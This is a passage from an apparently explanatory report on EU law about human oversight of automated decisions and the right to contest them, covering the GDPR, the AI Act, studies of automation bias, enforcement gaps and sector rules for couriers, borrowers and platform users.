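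A decent argument on the other side is that the Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and it should not matter to an applicant whether the bank bought the score or produced it. Otherwise a lender could escape the judgment by calculating the score itself.

In most cases the two interpretations lead to the same result. If an employee approves whatever the model suggests, her involvement is nominal and Article 22 applies under both. The interpretations differ when an employee reads every file carefully and agrees with the model 97% of the time. On Laux and Ruschemeier's interpretation, her refusals might still fall under Article 22, and the bank would need one of the exceptions to be allowed to make them. That would help applicants, but it would give the word "solely" little effect. The CJEU has not yet ruled on a case like this.

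Laux and Ruschemeier also consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. They suggest that expert witnesses look for automation bias in an organisation's records, including the time stamps on its overseers' decisions. The same records could show whether a human was really involved. If an employee confirmed 40 refusals in ten minutes, an applicant can argue convincingly that nobody considered hers. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, so a bank that complies with the Act may create evidence that its human involvement was a formality. The applicant will usually need an authority or a court to obtain the logs for her.

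### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish taking part in a decision from overseeing it by what would happen if the person did nothing. If there would be no decision, the person is part of the decision process, or "in the loop". If the process would still produce a decision but the person could prevent or change it, she is "on the loop". They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

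If a bank can't send a refusal until an employee clicks "confirm", she is in the loop, however little thought she gives it. If refusals go out at 6 p.m. unless she stops them, she is on the loop. Someone who studies last week's refusals and recommends a different threshold is also on the loop, but can only affect later applicants.

Baum and Laux interpret human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act as the power to stop the system, held by someone prepared for the task and able to intervene effectively. The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR suggests a different role, in which a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. An organisation can therefore have either without the other. An employee who confirms every refusal without reading it fills the second role but does not oversee the system. An employee who watches for faults and halts a bad batch does oversee it, without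 taking part in ordinary refusals.

Whether oversight takes away the right to contest therefore depends largely on the overseer's role. If she can only step in to stop or override the system, the refusals she lets through remain automated and the applicants keep their rights under Article 22 of the GDPR. They lose those rights if the bank also has her review each refusal before it takes effect and she does so seriously.

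Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but warn that someone who helps run a process has less critical distance from it and is exposed to automation bias. They suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level. For example, a bank could have loan officers decide on applications and another employee look for patterns in the results. This would improve oversight, but it would not restore anyone's right to contest, because the loan officers would still be making the decisions.

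The distinction works less well for an employee who reads every file before 6 p.m. and lets most of the refusals go out. By Baum and Laux's definition she is a switch, because those refusals would have gone out without her. Yet she has considered each application as thoroughly as a conscientious gate would. A court applying the 2017 guidelines would probably care more about what she considered than about what would have happened without her. Baum and Laux recognise that such vigilance matters for good oversight, and they leave open what legally counts as a decision.

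They also somewhat underestimate Article 22. They write that a perfunctory human presence can satisfy its wording, and they consider effective oversight under Article 14 potentially stronger protection. That may be true of the wording alone, but the Working Party and the Amsterdam court both refused to accept a perfunctory presence. In practice, a bank that wants to keep its decisions outside Article 22 needs a human reviewer who actually considers the cases.

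Whether banks will want this depends partly on cost. A bank that can rely on the contract exception may find it cheaper to automate refusals and have employees review only the few that applicants contest. If automation isn't necessary for its loan contracts, the bank generally has to involve people in the decisions or ask applicants for explicit consent. Under a proposed change to the GDPR, still before the European Parliament in November 2026, the fact that a person could make the decision would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary, as Turki explains. More lenders could then automate lawfully, which could give more applicants a right to contest.

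### Four versions of a refused loan

When a bank refuses a loan after its fraud software flags the application, the applicant's rights depend on whether a human was really involved and whether Annex III of the AI Act lists the system. The Annex III entry on credit scoring excludes fraud detection, so this applicant's rights can differ from those of someone refused because of a credit score.

| How the bank refused her | Annex III? | Explanation | Human intervention | Right to contest |
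|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software refused her because of her credit score | Yes | Yes, under the GDPR | Yes | Yes |
| Software refused her because of a fraud flag | No | Yes, under the GDPR | Yes | Yes |
| An employee seriously weighed her credit score and refused her | Yes | Yes, under Article 86 of the AI Act | No | No general right |
| An employee investigated the fraud flag and refused her | No | No clear right, but she can get a copy of her data | No | No general right |

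The entries for automated refusals assume that the bank can rely on a contract or explicit consent. The explanation under Article 86 is subject to the AI Act's delays and exemptions, so for now an applicant is hardly better off if an employee weighed their score than if an employee investigated their fraud flag. The table covers only the AI Act and the GDPR, but separate EU rules on consumer credit and platform work close the gap for some borrowers and workers.

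The right to contest does not depend on whether a system is on the Annex III list. The listing affects only the right to an explanation, and only when a human was involved. Someone whom an employee wrongly treats as a fraudster has the weakest position of the four, although the refusal may harm her more than a low credit score would.

Human involvement leaves the most surprising gap in high-risk uses. When an employee weighs a credit score and refuses a loan, the applicant may learn from the bank's explanation that a debt she has paid off was decisive. She can ask the bank to reconsider, but neither law obliges it to do so. The same is true of a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after considering a ranking. Lawmakers listed these uses as high-risk because mistakes in them can do serious harm, and organisations are likely to keep people involved in them.

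The explanation may still help her to contest. If the bank describes the procedure honestly, she may find out that it refuses everyone below 580 and that employees almost never make exceptions. She can then argue that the human involvement was a token gesture, so Article 22 applies to the refusal. This gives the bank an incentive to overstate its employee's role. After the Uber judgment, it should expect to have to back up its description, but only if she takes the matter to an authority or a court.

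Human involvement can also remove protection under the AI Act. Some systems are exempt from the high-risk class if they only look for deviations from earlier human decisions and are not meant to replace or influence those decisions "without proper human review". One example in the Act's recitals is software that checks whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading pattern. If she lowers a student's mark after such a check, the student may be unable to use either Article 86 or Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may follow such a system's suggestions out of automation bias even if it is only meant to support them.

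### What else a refused applicant can use

Several other rights apply whether or not a human was involved, though each covers only some errors.

The applicant's best remedy for the error about the paid-off debt is the right to rectification, which lets people have wrong facts about them corrected. Once the bank has corrected the record, the applicant can apply again, but the bank does not have to reopen the old refusal.

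Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to the use of their data on grounds relating to their particular situation. The controller must then stop, unless it has compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests or needs the data for legal claims. This right applies only if the controller relies on its legitimate interests or on a public task. A bank that assesses a loan application usually relies on the steps needed to enter into a contract, so the applicant has no right to object. A credit agency is more likely to rely on legitimate interests. If a person's objection succeeds, the agency has to stop using the data, but a bank may be as unwilling to lend to someone with no score as to someone with a low one.

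Equality law applies to the substance of the decision. EU directives prohibit discrimination based on sex and on racial or ethnic origin in access to services, including loans. In employment, they also cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, and many national laws go further. These rules apply whether a person or a model discriminated. If the bank's model gives lower scores to everyone in a district where most residents belong to an ethnic minority, this may be indirect discrimination unless the bank can justify it. If the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the bank must prove that there was none.

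Those first facts are hard to obtain. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% that the provider in their example treats as fair. But the employer could reasonably see nothing unfair, since inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. Laux and Ruschemeier add that EU equality law has so far relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition.

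The CJEU made discrimination slightly easier to prove in Meister, a 2012 case about a rejected job applicant. It held that an employer does not have to tell the applicant whether it hired someone else, but that refusing to disclose any information can help to establish a presumption of discrimination. The same might apply to an employer that ignores a request under Article 86. None of this helps someone whom the bank turned down for a foolish but non-discriminatory reason.

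Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy before a tribunal to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated. The applicant can therefore rely on it only if the bank has violated another of her EU rights. It can strengthen a claim for equal treatment or for an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. In Egenberger, a 2018 case about a church employer, the CJEU confirmed that people can rely on Article 47 in disputes with private parties. But EU law contains no general right to a correct credit decision, so if the employee only misjudged her, there is no violation for a court to remedy.

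### Why public bodies are easier to challenge

If a welfare office refuses someone housing benefit after an official has weighed a score, Article 22 does not apply, just as in the bank's case. But the claimant can usually appeal under national administrative law, however large or small a part the software played. In the Netherlands, for example, she generally has six weeks to object. The authority normally has to hear her and reconsider the decision, which gives her most of what Article 22(3) would have given her. If it upholds the refusal, she can also go to court.

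The difference comes from whether people have a legal right to what they apply for. A claimant who meets the legal conditions for a benefit is entitled to it, so a court can check whether the office applied the conditions correctly. Nobody is entitled to a loan from a particular bank or a job with a particular employer. A bank may refuse a loan for almost any lawful reason, and a court will not normally replace the bank's judgement with its own.

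Public authorities must also respect the Charter whenever they implement EU law. In Ligue des droits humains (2022), the CJEU considered the automated screening of airline passengers' data. EU law already required an official to check each match individually before acting on it. The Court nevertheless held that passengers must be able to understand how the screening criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. It added that opaque self-learning systems could deprive them of an effective remedy. So the human check did not replace the right to challenge the result. No comparable judgment protects people who apply to a bank once an employee has considered their case.

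People have less protection against public bodies before the final decision. Tax authorities use software to select returns for closer inspection, and a person can usually appeal against the resulting tax bill but not against having been selected. After SCHUFA, the Dutch government asked the data protection regulator how Article 22 applies to such tools, and the regulator replied in October 2024 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*, 2024). In response, the Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst) acknowledged the regulator's concern that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst could not yet prove that it did.

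Appeals also work less well if nobody knows that software was involved. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, a study of automated systems in migration and asylum, Palmiotto (2024) argues that the legal definitions miss the many systems that assist officials without replacing them. An asylum seeker may be able to appeal against a refusal but never learn that a program had flagged her account as doubtful. The judge would then review the official's reasons but not the program that influenced them.

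Treating private firms more leniently is partly justified, because a refused borrower can try another bank but a benefit claimant cannot apply to another welfare office. This argument is weaker when most lenders buy scores from the same agency, or when many employers use the same recruitment software. The same error can then lead several firms to refuse an applicant, and if an employee at each firm seriously considers the score, the applicant gains no right to contest any of the refusals.

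## Do oversight and contestation protect people in practice?

Researchers have run many experiments on human oversight. In most of them, people make a series of decisions with advice from a computer, some of it wrong or biased. Researchers have studied contestation much less, and there are no EU-wide statistics on how many people use Article 22 of the GDPR or how often they succeed.

The studies measure three different things. For a bank's lending decisions, they would be:

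- **accuracy:** whether the bank approves people who will repay and refuses people who won't
- **fairness of outcomes:** whether, for example, men and women with similar finances get loans equally often
- **perceived fairness:** whether applicants believe that the bank treated them fairly

A safeguard can improve one of these without improving the others. For example, an employee who corrects typing errors makes lending decisions more accurate but may do nothing about a bias against one district. A considerate letter can make a refused applicant feel better about a wrong decision.

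### Do overseers catch wrong outputs?

In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers looked at whether each estimate fell above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one, so experts gave up a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice in about 7% of all assessments.

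That rate understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. The experts had also made their own estimates before they saw the advice, whereas a bank employee who sees a score of 540 before she opens the file has no earlier judgement to defend.

Small inconveniences also affect how many errors people correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. If a bank's software lets an employee confirm a refusal with one click but makes her fill in a form to override it, the bank should therefore expect fewer overrides, even of scores she thinks are wrong.

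Even a diligent overseer may not make decisions more accurate. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) discusses a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies that combined people with AI. On average, the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people made the result worse when the AI was better.

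Credit scoring may well belong to the second group, since statistical models are good at predicting defaults from thousands of past loans. Wilson and colleagues conclude that better models may lead to worse outcomes, but this doesn't quite follow, because the review compared each combination of person and model with whichever of the two did better alone. A person working with an excellent model could do worse than that model alone and still do better than they would with a mediocre one.

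Improving average accuracy is also not the main purpose of oversight under the AI Act. A bank might reasonably accept slightly more defaults if its overseer caught the rare loan refusal based on someone else's debts. The averages in the review do not measure how often people catch such errors.

Most of these experiments may exaggerate how readily an experienced loan officer would accept a machine's recommendation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews studies that tested for automation bias. Nine found it and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers who were paid per task and had no stake in the judgments they made, such as whether an offender would commit another crime. The bias was much weaker or absent when specialists did work resembling their real jobs.

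That is encouraging for oversight, as long as people have a reason to care about their work. But a loan officer who must clear 300 files by evening has some of the same incentives as the online workers.

Laboratory experiments also seldom last long enough to show how habits develop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk assessment tool and then drifted back towards their old practice. A bank that tests its overseers only in the month it installs a system could overestimate or underestimate how well they will oversee it later.

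### Do overseers prevent discrimination?

The closest test of the AI Act's assumptions comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job, and decided how much of a profitable investment to return to the person who had lent them the money. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would perform well. A "generic" version, whose inputs included gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and somewhat less strongly favoured Germans. A "fair" version did not receive either input.

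Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. One group worked without AI, another with the fair version and a third with the generic one. The professionals earned more if the person they chose did well. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

| Advice | Professionals | Effect on gender | Effect on nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
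| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | 474 | No clear preference | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | 477 | Favoured men | Discriminated against Italians |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, although they knew which one they were using. This casts doubt on the approach in Article 14 of the AI Act, which tries to counter automation bias by making overseers aware of it. The warning in the experiment concerned discrimination, not over-reliance, but it was more specific than the general training a bank is likely to give.

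However, the professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine. They also found that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

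The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) drew the stronger conclusion that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. The experiment doesn't show whether oversight reduced or increased the generic AI's discrimination, because that AI did not decide alone in any group. The professionals probably chose more women than the AI would have, since it strongly favoured men and they often ignored it. If so, oversight reduced the discrimination but did not prevent it.

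Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the participants. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when the guidelines conflicted with their own view of fairness. The sample is tiny, but their reluctance is what one would expect if overseers answer to the deployer.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which people followed biased advice much more closely. The 528 participants screened CVs with help from simulated language models that preferred candidates of particular races. They followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was only moderate. The gap between 55% and 90% suggests that reliance depends heavily on the task and on how people see the advice, so neither figure can be used to predict what a particular bank's staff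 would do.

The same paper mentions an audit of leading language models that used more than 360,000 randomised CVs. The models gave Black men lower scores but overcorrected in favour of Black women. An overseer who compared only the average scores of Black and white candidates might see little wrong, because the two errors would partly cancel out.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching a CV database by hand, automatic matching of candidates to jobs, and a mixture of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the AI-only lists, and they became fairer as the recruiters deliberated more. The study looked only at gender, and recruiters who search by hand are not overseeing an AI. But it does show that people can make outcomes fairer, at least if they have time to think.

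### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, argued in 2022 that oversight rules can do harm as well as fail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggested that people mostly could not. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, he wrote that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

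Suppose a welfare office wants to buy a system that often mistakes irregular earnings for fraud. An oversight rule lets the office answer critics by promising that an official will check every case, instead of having to defend the system itself. If the official then misses an error, she gets the blame, although managers chose the system and set her workload, and the supplier wrote the software. The managers and the supplier can point to her review as the safeguard they provided.

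Wilson and colleagues call the general practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe without revealing what the human does. EU law gives deployers another reason to use the phrase, since showing human involvement may let them avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.

Green's argument applies only partly to the AI Act, because the Act also requires providers to manage risks, check their training data and achieve appropriate accuracy. It treats oversight mainly as protection against the risks that remain. A bank could not lawfully excuse a badly built credit model by pointing to the employee who oversees it. But the provider of a credit-scoring system certifies its own compliance, so outsiders may not discover how much the system depends on the overseer until something goes wrong.

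Green wanted to keep people involved in these decisions, but he proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. Under the AI Act, some deployers must describe their oversight measures in a fundamental rights impact assessment, but they do not have to show evidence that people using those measures catch errors. Requiring that evidence would address much of Green's criticism while keeping human oversight.

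### Do better conditions make better overseers?

Defenders of oversight can reply that most failures come from poor conditions. An employee with proper training, enough time, real authority and a good interface might do much better than the average participant in an experiment. Some evidence supports this, but it is uneven.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public in an identification task. Members of the public switched from their own answer to follow incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets did so in 3.9%. The cadets were no more likely than the public to accept correct advice. Their training, or some other difference from the public, seems to have made them more resistant to bad advice but not better at recognising good advice.

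A bank overseer who ignores a mistaken score of 540 helps the applicant, but one who ignores a correct score of 640 because she distrusts the model harms the applicant. The cadet study also covers only people who follow wrong advice, not those who overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it.

The recruiters on the real platform produced fairer lists when they deliberated more. In the tumour experiment, wrong advice led participants to abandon a correct judgement about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure. But the resulting errors seemed to be larger under time pressure, an effect that counting errors alone would miss.

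Interface designers can make overriding an AI as easy as confirming its advice. They can also withhold the AI's advice when its confidence is low, so that people don't follow bad advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding advice in this way reduced the harm from automation bias among clinicians, but they missed more conditions that were present (false negatives). When a system usually gives warnings, people may take the absence of one as reassurance.

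**Authority** is probably the condition that matters most for applicants, and it has the weakest evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the system should not harm the careers of overseers whose employers measure how many cases they handle, and that overseers should be trained on cases in which the system is known to be wrong. Both proposals are sensible, but they are design advice rather than findings about what works.

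The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also asked for guidance on when to override the system and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Guidance is fairly easy to provide. To give feedback on refusals, a bank could approve a small random sample of applicants below the threshold and see who repays. This would cost money, but the bank would also learn something about the model.

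The deployer controls most of these conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, whereas research traces the bias partly to people's motivation and to how their organisation works. For example, a software company can show a bank employee a warning, but it can't reduce the employee's caseload.

### How many people contest, and how many succeed?

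Contesting a decision can help an applicant only if she knows that a system made it, knows that she has a right to challenge it, sends a request and persuades whoever reviews it. People can drop out at every step, and only the last two produce much of a record.

In the EU's 2019 Eurobarometer survey on the GDPR, only 41% of respondents had heard of a right to have a say when decisions are automated, making it the least known of the rights in the survey. Fewer than one in ten said they had used it. Both figures may be too high, since people could easily have counted an ordinary complaint to customer service. The survey did not measure whether the people who used the right got a different decision.

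From December 2027, the AI Act's duty to notify people about high-risk systems should help at the first step, but it will not help much at the second because the notice does not have to mention any right to contest.

The best figures on what happens when appeals are easy come from online platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to let users challenge decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million decisions over roughly two years, and that platforms had reversed about 30% of them. Users can also go to independent dispute settlement bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

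These numbers do not show that 30% of moderation decisions are wrong, because most decisions go unchallenged and people who think they have a good case are more likely to appeal. The two reversal rates are also not directly comparable, because the few users who go to an outside body probably differ from the millions who appeal in an app. Still, companies changed a strikingly large number of their own decisions when they reviewed them.

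Some of this carries over to a refused loan. The figures suggest that people will contest decisions in large numbers if the decision comes with a notice and a simple way to respond, and that review often changes the result. Both points support the Working Party's advice to put a link to an appeal next to the automated decision.

The 30% itself carries over badly, for several reasons:

- A user can usually see that her post has gone, whereas an applicant may not know that a model scored her.
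- The reviewer of a post has the whole post in front of them. The reviewer of a loan may need bank statements or a letter from a hospital.
- Restoring a post costs the platform almost nothing, but a bank that reverses a refusal risks the money.
- The platform checks a post against published rules, while a bank has wide freedom to decide whom it lends to.

The first of these would reduce the number of challenges, and the other three would probably reduce the share that succeed. A bank might therefore reverse far fewer than 30% of contested refusals even if all its reviews were fair. Regulators could ask large lenders to report how many automated refusals they issue, how many are contested and how many are reversed, as platforms already do for their own decisions.

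The experiments on oversight are also relevant to contestation, because a person reviews the contested refusal. If she sees the original score before reading the applicant's letter, she may lean towards it, as an overseer would. But she has an advantage over the overseer because the applicant has told her where to look. For example, an error about a paid-off debt is hard to miss if the letter comes with a receipt.

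Contestation is therefore probably the stronger safeguard against errors of this kind, but it is a poor safeguard when a system is slightly biased against a whole district.

### What makes a decision feel fair

Experiments on perceived fairness usually ask people to imagine that an algorithm has decided something about them. *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons et al., 2022) asked participants to choose between ways of reviewing such a decision that differed in who carried out the review, how, and how long it took. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest. Some of their reasons were about dignity and being understood, but they also thought this kind of review gave them the best chance of a favourable result.

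In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a loan decision and separately varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made people think they had been better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Both raised people's overall sense of fairness. They found no evidence that human oversight had any effect.

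The two results conflict less than they may appear to, because the studies looked at different kinds of human involvement. Participants in the earlier study valued a human who would listen to them after the decision. In the later study, oversight meant a human inside the process whom the applicant would never meet. Applicants may find it hard to distinguish that person from the rest of the bank.

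*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) reports that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human is involved. This does not contradict Yurrita and colleagues, because trusting a system is different from believing that it treated you fairly. It also helps explain why companies advertise human involvement. In a further study in 2025, Yurrita and colleagues found that people's sense of fairness depended on who made the decision, largely through how competent and honest they thought that decision-maker was.

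People's reactions to an imagined loan refusal are weak evidence of how they would react to a real one. Someone who needs the money may care much more about the result than the procedure. Designing systems to score well on perceived fairness is also risky, because a bank could add a "contest this decision" button, reject every challenge and still score well with people who never tried it. Perceived fairness is worth measuring, but only together with figures on how many challenges succeed.

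This evidence suggests that the law gives some people the safeguard that people value less. If an employee weighs an applicant's score and then refuses her a loan, she gets human involvement but loses the right to contest the decision. In the experiment, the right to contest made the loan decision seem fairer, but human involvement did not.

### Who will enforce the rules?

Protection in practice depends heavily on whether anyone checks compliance. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, complaints from individuals will be essential to enforcing the Act effectively. People need an authority that will take those complaints, and the Act required every member state to designate its market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025.

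In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) found that in March 2026 the Commission's list named a single point of contact for only eight of the 27 member states. Three of the eight, those in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, were still waiting for a final national decision. Marcelin also reports researchers' concern that leaving so much to national authorities could make enforcement uneven.

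The situation had improved somewhat by the summer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine member states that had designated both required kinds of authority by 17 June, one to supervise the market and one to approve outside testing bodies. Another 12, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, had partly done so or were preparing a law. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated none.

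Other counts are more favourable. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) listed 41 market surveillance authorities across 30 European countries on 1 September. But it treats Austria as having a central AI authority, which the Future of Life Institute describes as a service desk that has not yet received the powers of one. About two thirds of the countries have divided the job among several existing regulators. Ireland, for example, has designated 15 authorities. This makes sense for banks, which already have a supervisor that understands lending, but it gives a complainant more authorities to choose from.

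A good entry in such a table can mean little in practice, as in Denmark. The Future of Life Institute classed the country as "clear" because a 2025 law had named its authorities. But when the Act's transparency rules started to apply in August 2026, the responsible ministry said it was still working out who would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A bill to settle the matter had lapsed because of the March election. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that someone who came across an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

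All 27 member states have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen. But these bodies depend on the market surveillance authority for a company's documents, so in a country without such an authority, they have nobody to ask for the documents.

The high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, so governments still have a year to prepare. Naming an authority is easier than staffing it, because checking whether a bank's overseer is effective requires people who can read logs, run tests and tell a careful reviewer from one who is only fast. Banks, technology companies and AI laboratories want to hire the same people and usually pay more.

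Data protection authorities are in a better position, since they have enforced the GDPR since 2018. The Uber fine shows that they can act on automated decisions, though it took them about six years. Their next large effort will be on automated decision-making in recruitment, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chose on 11 November 2026 as the topic of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. This will be the sixth of these actions, in which national authorities examine the same issue at the same time.

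The action will cover tools that screen candidates, including AI tools. It will focus on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and on the related right of access. Authorities join voluntarily, so a candidate's chances of benefiting may depend on where the employer is based. The Board had not yet said which authorities would take part.

The topic is well chosen because rejected candidates are badly placed to act for themselves. They often hear nothing from the employer, and few want a dispute with a company they may apply to again. An authority can ask for the records of thousands of applications without waiting for a candidate to complain.

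It will also have to decide what counts as human involvement when employers nearly always claim some. If software ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 applications, she has made a real decision about those 20. But nobody has looked at the other 380, so it is hard to see their rejections as anything but solely automated.

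## What other arrangements have lawmakers adopted or proposed?

Under the GDPR and the AI Act, people generally cannot contest a decision once an employee has seriously considered it. Three other EU laws, on platform work, consumer credit and online platforms, let people have a decision reviewed whether or not a human took part in it, but each covers only its own field. The UK has loosened its version of Article 22 of the GDPR, and the European Commission has proposed loosening the EU original.

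### Couriers and drivers

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who get their work through an app, whether they are employees or self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a courier generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, because EU directives bind states.

Article 10 of the directive requires a platform to evaluate, at least every two years, how the decisions its automated systems take or support affect the people who work through it. The platform must involve workers' representatives and have enough staff for this task, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The AI Act places similar staffing requirements on deployers, such as banks, but it does not include the directive's ban on dismissing, disciplining or otherwise penalising overseers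 for doing their job, for example by reversing a suspension.

If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed people's rights, the platform must act to prevent such problems in future, if necessary by changing the system or ending its use. Workers' representatives receive the results, and individual workers and the authorities can request them. By contrast, the AI Act gives loan applicants no right to see a bank's fundamental rights impact assessment.

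Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or take any other decision that does comparable harm. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent.

Article 11 then adds a review. Suppose a delivery app flags a courier for fraud because his phone's location jumped ten kilometres in a minute, and an employee looks at the flag and suspends him on a Friday. The courier has these rights:

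- The platform must give him written reasons by that Friday, the day the suspension takes effect.
- He can discuss the facts and the reasons with a contact person who has the training and authority for that task.
- He can ask for a review, and the platform must send him a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks.
- If the suspension infringed his rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or offer adequate compensation if it cannot.

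The courier has these rights even though an employee suspended him, because Article 11 covers decisions that a system made or supported. In the Amsterdam case against Uber, the driver whom the company had interviewed could not rely on Article 22, because a human had really intervened. Under the directive, that driver could still have asked for a review.

This also gives companies less to gain from exaggerating their employees' role. A bank avoids Article 22 if it persuades a court that its staff seriously considered an application. If a platform proves the same about a courier's suspension, it shows only that it complied with Article 10, and it still owes the courier a review.

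The directive does not define what the human has to do before suspending a worker, so a platform could have one employee approve 200 suspensions in an hour. Courts would probably apply the GDPR's idea of meaningful involvement. Article 11 also does not specify who must carry out the review, so it could be a close colleague of the person who made the decision. The platform must correct a decision only if it infringed the worker's rights, so a harsh but lawful suspension may stand.

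National data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of these articles and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher maximum. A courier therefore doesn't have to search for the right authority, as he may have to under the AI Act.

The directive covers only platforms that organise work, so it does not apply to a warehouse worker whose employer uses software to plan shifts and flag lateness. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management that would cover workers more generally.

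### Borrowers

For most of the refused loan applicants in the earlier examples, the more useful law is the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. Article 18 gives a consumer rights whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. She can ask the lender for:

- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
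- a chance to express her point of view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan

"Involves" is much broader than the GDPR's "solely". An applicant can therefore demand a review even if an employee weighed her score before refusing her credit, and the bank must tell her about that right. If the refusal was based on a credit database, the bank must also tell her which database it used and what it found there, so she has a decent chance of noticing if the record still shows a debt she has paid off.

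The directive sets no deadline for the review and does not require a different employee to conduct it. The bank can also still refuse credit. If the reviewer confirms that the debt is paid but decides that the applicant's income is too low, she has received everything she is entitled to under Article 18. The directive does require member states to provide an out-of-court procedure for disputes about the rights it creates, which is cheaper than suing.

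The Consumer Credit Directive generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages and business loans. The older Mortgage Credit Directive only requires lenders to tell refused applicants when the decision was based on automated processing. Applicants whom a bank employee refuses after investigating a fraud flag already have the weakest position under the GDPR and the AI Act. The Consumer Credit Directive probably doesn't help them either, because suspecting fraud is different from assessing creditworthiness.

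### Users of online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires human involvement mainly at the appeal stage. It does not prohibit an online platform from removing a post or suspending an account by software alone. But Article 17 requires the platform to give the user its reasons and say whether it used automated means, and Article 20 requires it to run a free internal complaint system.

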